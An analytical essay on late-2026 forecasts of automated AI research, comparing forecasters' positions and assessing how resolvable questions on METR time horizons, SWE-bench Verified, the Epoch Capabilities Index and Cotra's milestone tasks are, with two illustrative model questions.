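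Patel also accepts that data matters a great deal. A study Patel commissioned compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But the main data improvements were better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text. AI researchers do this work, so AI could take it over. This argument is good for pretraining but less convincing for the skills of a lawyer or a manager, where the missing data may be a record of how people do the job.

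In *The five most important debates in AI right now*, Lee and Thompson (2026) list conditions that would have to hold for AI to be close to improving itself. AI would have to keep getting better at writing code, move from narrow tasks to open-ended ones, and take over more of engineers' work without loss of quality. Researchers at the leading companies and outside evaluators would also have to judge its work better than that of the best human coders. Plenty of public evidence supports the first condition, but the others are much harder to confirm from outside the companies. METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions alone suggests that the move to open-ended work is incomplete.

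### Where the forecasters stood by the end of November

Patel changed position more than most. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible.

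In an interview published on 16 November, Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nothing slowed development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking in a personal capacity. Two days later, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, but worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Mowshowitz also thought many of the new forecasts looked like overdue corrections, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months.

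Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed their disagreement on Patel's podcast on 27 November. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Kokotajlo thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median forecast for full automation of all work was 2040.

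The two men disagree less than the gap between those dates would imply, because one date is for automating AI research and the other is for automating everything, which is a much bigger job. Both agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% isn't huge, and that either probability is high enough to need a plan. Erdil also expects major advances in 2027, including AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

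Few of these forecasters worked independently. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's article before publication, and Thomas Larsen, their colleague at the AI Futures Project, helped Patel research and write the November essay. Nearly all the forecasters cite the same METR report. Their agreement that automation is closer than they had thought is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently.

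## Which questions are precise enough to matter

Events in 2027 could show whether Ege Erdil or Daniel Kokotajlo is closer to the truth about an intelligence explosion, but only if people agree beforehand on what would count as evidence. Few published questions are suitable, because most that bear directly on the disagreement have no rule an outsider could apply to resolve them. The questions with the clearest rules are mostly about benchmark scores.

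### Five tests

A question that could settle such a disagreement should pass five tests:

1. **Source and date.** The rules name where to find the answer and when to read it.
2. **Public evidence.** Outsiders can see the facts that decide it.
3. **Lasting measure.** The measure will still work at the deadline.
4. **Little discretion.** Two honest judges would reach the same verdict.
5. **Informative answer.** The answer would change a reasonable person's view of what comes next.

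Bayes' rule gives a way to put a number on the last test:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this answer if automated AI research is near) / (chance of this answer if it isn't)

Suppose someone thinks automated AI research is equally likely to be near or far off. If a forecasting question has a 60% chance of resolving "yes" in the first case and a 10% chance in the second, a "yes" multiplies the odds that automated AI research is near by six, raising the probability from 50% to 86%. A "no" lowers it to 31%. But if the chance of a "yes" is 95% in both cases, neither answer changes the probability. Many benchmark questions are close to this second kind. The scores in AI Digest's 2025 survey, for example, did little to show who was right about human-level AI by 2030.

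The table applies the tests to eleven questions. Two come from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), and one from the forecasts Ajeya Cotra scored in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Question | Source and date | Public evidence | Lasting measure | Little discretion | Informative answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 (Metaculus) | yes | yes | no | yes | no | Exact but uninformative |
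| AI solves the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad (Planned Obsolescence) | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | Easy to settle, and the answer was expected |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | partly | yes | no | partly | partly | The test broke |
| Top Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026 (Manifold) | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly | Good, unless the scale changes |
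| Doubling time of METR's time horizon in 2026 (Manifold) | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | Good, if METR has long enough tasks |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies at the end of 2026 (AI Digest) | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | Sound but indirect |
| A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | yes | no | yes | partly | partly | Clear rule about a secret number |
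| Most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists (Forecasting Research Institute) | partly | yes | partly | no | yes | Measures opinion, probably late |
| An AI team beats human-led research on equal time and compute (State of AI Report) | partly | partly | yes | no | yes | Good idea without rules |
| Arrival of an Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | no | no | yes | no | yes | Important, but nobody can observe it |
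| "AGI 2027" (State of AI Report) | no | no | no | no | no | Has no definition |

### Why exact questions reveal little

The ARC-AGI-2 question is precisely worded, but the crowd already expects 96.5%, so a result of 94% or 98% would not change anyone's view of 2027.

A deeper reason for the pattern, according to Cotra, is that the tasks in the January forecasts were partly chosen for being easy to specify, which also makes them disproportionately easy for AI. When success is defined exactly, a computer can often grade it, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. AI therefore tends to reach exactly worded milestones early. These milestones are a poor guide to work such as choosing a research direction, where nobody knows for months whether the choice was right.

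The most important milestones are hard to verify. An Automated Coder, for example, is defined by whether a company would rather lose its software engineers or its coding AI, and no company will try both and compare. Layoffs wouldn't settle the question, since companies lay people off for many reasons, and an executive's statement would be hard to trust if the company was trying to impress investors or reassure regulators.

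Cotra's own milestone, "parity", has the same weakness. A company reaches it when it would be better off firing all its human technical staff than getting rid of its AI agents. In January Cotra had forecast a slightly different event, when firing all those staff would slow the company by 25% or less. Cotra thinks the two would happen at about the same time, but an outsider couldn't date either.

### The limit of METR's tasks

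In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR couldn't be more exact because it had almost run out of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Fitting the curve requires tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, including some that the model usually fails. With so few long tasks, one or two results can change the estimate substantially.

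The result was clear evidence of fast progress, but it couldn't show whether the model's time horizon had already passed 24 hours, Cotra's median forecast for December. Small choices in the analysis had also begun to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less.

METR has since built a harder set of tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues published the new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. If a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach about 500 hours by the end of 2027. METR would have to employ someone for about three months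 to time them on one task of that length.

The new set also includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. These tasks resemble the disputed part of AI research more closely than programming exercises do, but people have to grade them, so the results again depend on the judge's discretion.

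A question about the doubling time is less vulnerable to measurement error than one about a particular horizon. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the same error would cancel out of a growth rate if it affected every model equally. However, doublings aren't all equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's leading models are well past that easier range, so this distorts comparisons with early models more than it distorts recent growth.

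A separate dispute is whether the horizon reflects performance on real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would equal five doublings, which is a delay of about a year and a half at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, even perfect measurements on METR's tasks would not settle when research will be automated.

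### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench Verified problem is a real bug report from an open-source project. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests and succeeds if the corrected program passes all of them. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers select 500 problems that seemed fair.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests accept only a fix that uses a particular function name, which the bug report never mentions. Others check for repairs to bugs that the bug report doesn't describe.

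That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The 2025 forecasts from *AI 2027* and AI Digest's respondents were both above 84%. This makes faulty problems a more plausible reason for the shortfall than they seemed under Epoch AI's lower estimate.

Models have since scored far above 84%. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Unless Anthropic had repaired the tests, the model must have passed at least 50 of the problems that OpenAI considers faulty. It may have memorised some of the answers. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions, and GPT-5.2 recalled the exact fix for one problem after a short hint. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench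 Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers.

METR objected that passing the tests doesn't show a fix is good enough to accept. According to a reader's AI-written comment on AI Futures Project's February grading, METR found that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass. When fixes are judged by the maintainers' standards, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these problems falls from about 50 minutes to about 8 minutes.

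Epoch AI now labels the benchmark SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". In February 2026 it upgraded the software that connects models to the problems, and the same models scored significantly higher. A forecast of "85%" that doesn't specify who runs the test and with what software can therefore be right under one setup and wrong under another.

The starting level is disputed too. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) wrote that the record was about 64% when *AI 2027* came out, well below the scenario's figure. Measured from 64%, the actual gain by mid-2025 was half the predicted gain instead of a fifth.

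### "AGI 2027"

According to State of AI Report (2026), every prediction in its yearly list names an event, a threshold and a deadline. One of the nine predictions for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It has a deadline but no threshold, and it leaves the event almost entirely undefined. Metaculus users and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, each using their own definition of general AI, expect it in 2030 and 2050 respectively. The wording echoes the title of *AI 2027* and may be partly a joke, but the prediction is on a list that the report's authors intend to grade.

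They grade the predictions themselves as hit, partial or miss. Partial means the prediction got the direction right but failed a specific condition. "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so the graders would have to invent one after seeing what happened.

Grading can require judgment even when a prediction includes a number. In 2021 the authors predicted that a small model would match the record of 90.88% on ImageNet, an image-recognition test. Google's model reached 89.53%, and they counted it as a hit. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, they graded two as hits, three as misses and five as partials. The success rate is 20% if partials count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. The authors publish a reason for every verdict and never edit the original wording, so readers can regrade the list themselves.

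The prediction about an autonomous AI team is much more precise. It specifies equal time and compute and requires the AI to set its own research agenda, but it still lacks a task, a measure of success and a judge.

### Cotra's ten tasks

In January 2026 Cotra named two tasks in each of five areas. Cotra thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing the easier one by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. This is how they stood on 13 August:

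| Area | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | not done |
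| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a named classic | not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | ambiguous |

The forecast about a mathematics paper had sounded like one of the clearest. Over the summer, AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, and Cotra announced on X that the forecast had been beaten. Several people replied that an AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. The forecast had said "write a paper", but Cotra had mainly been thinking about the mathematics, and decided to call it beaten "in spirit". If Cotra was well calibrated, about one of the five harder tasks should be done by December, so this one judgement could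 decide whether that group of forecasts looks accurate or too bold.

Cotra also had to interpret the *Pokémon* item. Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which Cotra considered close to a child's time. Cotra counted the task as done partly because the model seems to use much less computation than a child's brain, a comparison that the January wording didn't mention.

The question of whether an AI had organised a birthday party could not be settled for lack of evidence. Cotra used two AI models to help with the scoring. Fable's answer was that an AI had probably organised one without anyone documenting it, while the answer from OpenAI's Sol was that it probably hadn't happened yet. A question about a wedding is easier to settle, because Cotra would expect to hear about the first one planned entirely by AI.

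Cotra estimated that, overall, the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The mathematics results strongly support that, however one grades the paper, but the logistics and video tasks seemed only roughly on schedule.

### The case for judgement

A loosely worded question can still be answered when a specific measure fails. After OpenAI abolished its persuasion category, AI Digest's precise question about that category could not be answered, but a judge could still have assessed whether models had become dangerously persuasive. Cotra could use similar judgment in her verdict on the mathematics paper. The forecast was meant to track whether AI could do original mathematics, and if she had ruled only on the paper's prose style, she would have recorded a failure even though AI gained that ability that summer.

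Resolution rules can also reward forecasters for predicting something other than AI capabilities. Metaculus's question on weakly general AI depends partly on whether anyone attempts its tests, a factor that a panel of sensible judges could ignore.

But when a question is settled by judgement, forecasters have to predict how the judge will decide. This problem is worst when the judge also made the forecast, as with the State of AI Report, or when the grade depends on a single vague word. For example, *AI 2027* described its AIs as "frequently updated", and a reader who took that to mean every day or week graded the description a B or B minus.

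Fixed rules and a judge work well together if the judge steps in only when the rules fail. Manifold's question on the Epoch Capabilities Index does this by letting a named person adjust the answer if the meaning of the scores changes. The question would be stronger if the judge had no forecast at stake and the rules stated the question's purpose, so that traders knew what the judge would try to preserve.

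### A model question on benchmarks

The following question is an illustration, and no platform has posted it.

**How much will the best public model improve on the Epoch Capabilities Index during 2027?**

- **Source and date:** Epoch AI's public table of scores, read at noon UTC on 31 January 2028.
- **Models:** The comparison is between the highest-scoring model released to the public or to paying customers by 31 December 2026 and the highest-scoring one released by 31 December 2027. Both scores come from the same table.
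- **Answer:** 20 × (best 2027 score − best 2026 score) / (GPT-5's score − Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score).
- **Failure of the measure:** The administrators annul the question if Epoch AI has stopped updating the table, or if the 95% interval for the best 2027 model is more than 12 points wide.
- **Discretion:** None, except to correct an obvious typing error in the table.

The formula gives the same answer even if Epoch AI changes the scale of its scores, for example by doubling every score or adding 50 to all of them. The two reference models are currently 20 points apart, so the formula returns the plain difference between the two best scores.

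Reading both scores from one table deals with a subtler problem, which is that the gap between two models can change from one version of the table to another even when the models haven't changed. GPT-5.5 Pro is 6 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in one version and 8.6 points ahead in another, from Epoch AI.

At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, the answer would be 14. If the whole industry sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, it would be about 28. Each score is uncertain by roughly 3 points either way, and the difference by about 4 if the errors are independent. That is precise enough to distinguish a doubled pace from an unchanged one, but a result of 17 would be only weak evidence that the pace had increased.

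### A model question on research automation

An experiment can compare a team of people without AI to an AI without people, whereas nobody can watch a company choose between its engineers and its AI. METR tried part of such an experiment in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

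Randomly assigning participants and timing their work is much better than asking them how much faster they feel. But the pilot used one short task with an automatic measure of success. It also compared two AI models with each other, so the 1.8 doesn't show how much either model helps compared with having no AI. The question below, also an illustration, extends the method to longer work.

**Will a randomised trial published by 31 December 2027 find that AI working alone does better AI research than experienced people working without AI?**

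- **Source:** A public report by an organisation that no AI company owns or pays for the trial. The report must include the results of every team.
- **Projects:** At least six unpublished projects, each designed to take three researchers four weeks. The instructions give a goal in one paragraph and leave the choice of experiments to the team.
- **Teams:** At least three human teams per project, randomly assigned, whose members have each worked for two years or more in AI research. At least three separate AI runs per project, with no human help after the start.
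- **Resources:** The same computing budget for experiments on both sides. Running the AI itself may cost up to five times the human team's wages.
- **Scoring:** A hidden numerical test for half the projects. For the rest, five outside researchers rank the results without knowing who produced them.
- **Yes:** The median AI result beats the median human result on at least two thirds of the projects, and the 95% interval for the average difference excludes zero.
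- **No:** A qualifying trial finds anything else.
- **No trial:** The administrators annul the question.
- **Disputes:** Three judges, named at the start and with no published forecast on the subject, decide by majority and give written reasons.

Annulling the question if no trial takes place prevents a lack of interest in running one from being counted as evidence that AI lacks the ability, but the question may then never be answered. The human side of the trial alone would take 216 person-weeks, about eight times the staff time that METR spent on its assessment at Anthropic, so a sponsor would have to commit the money early in 2027.
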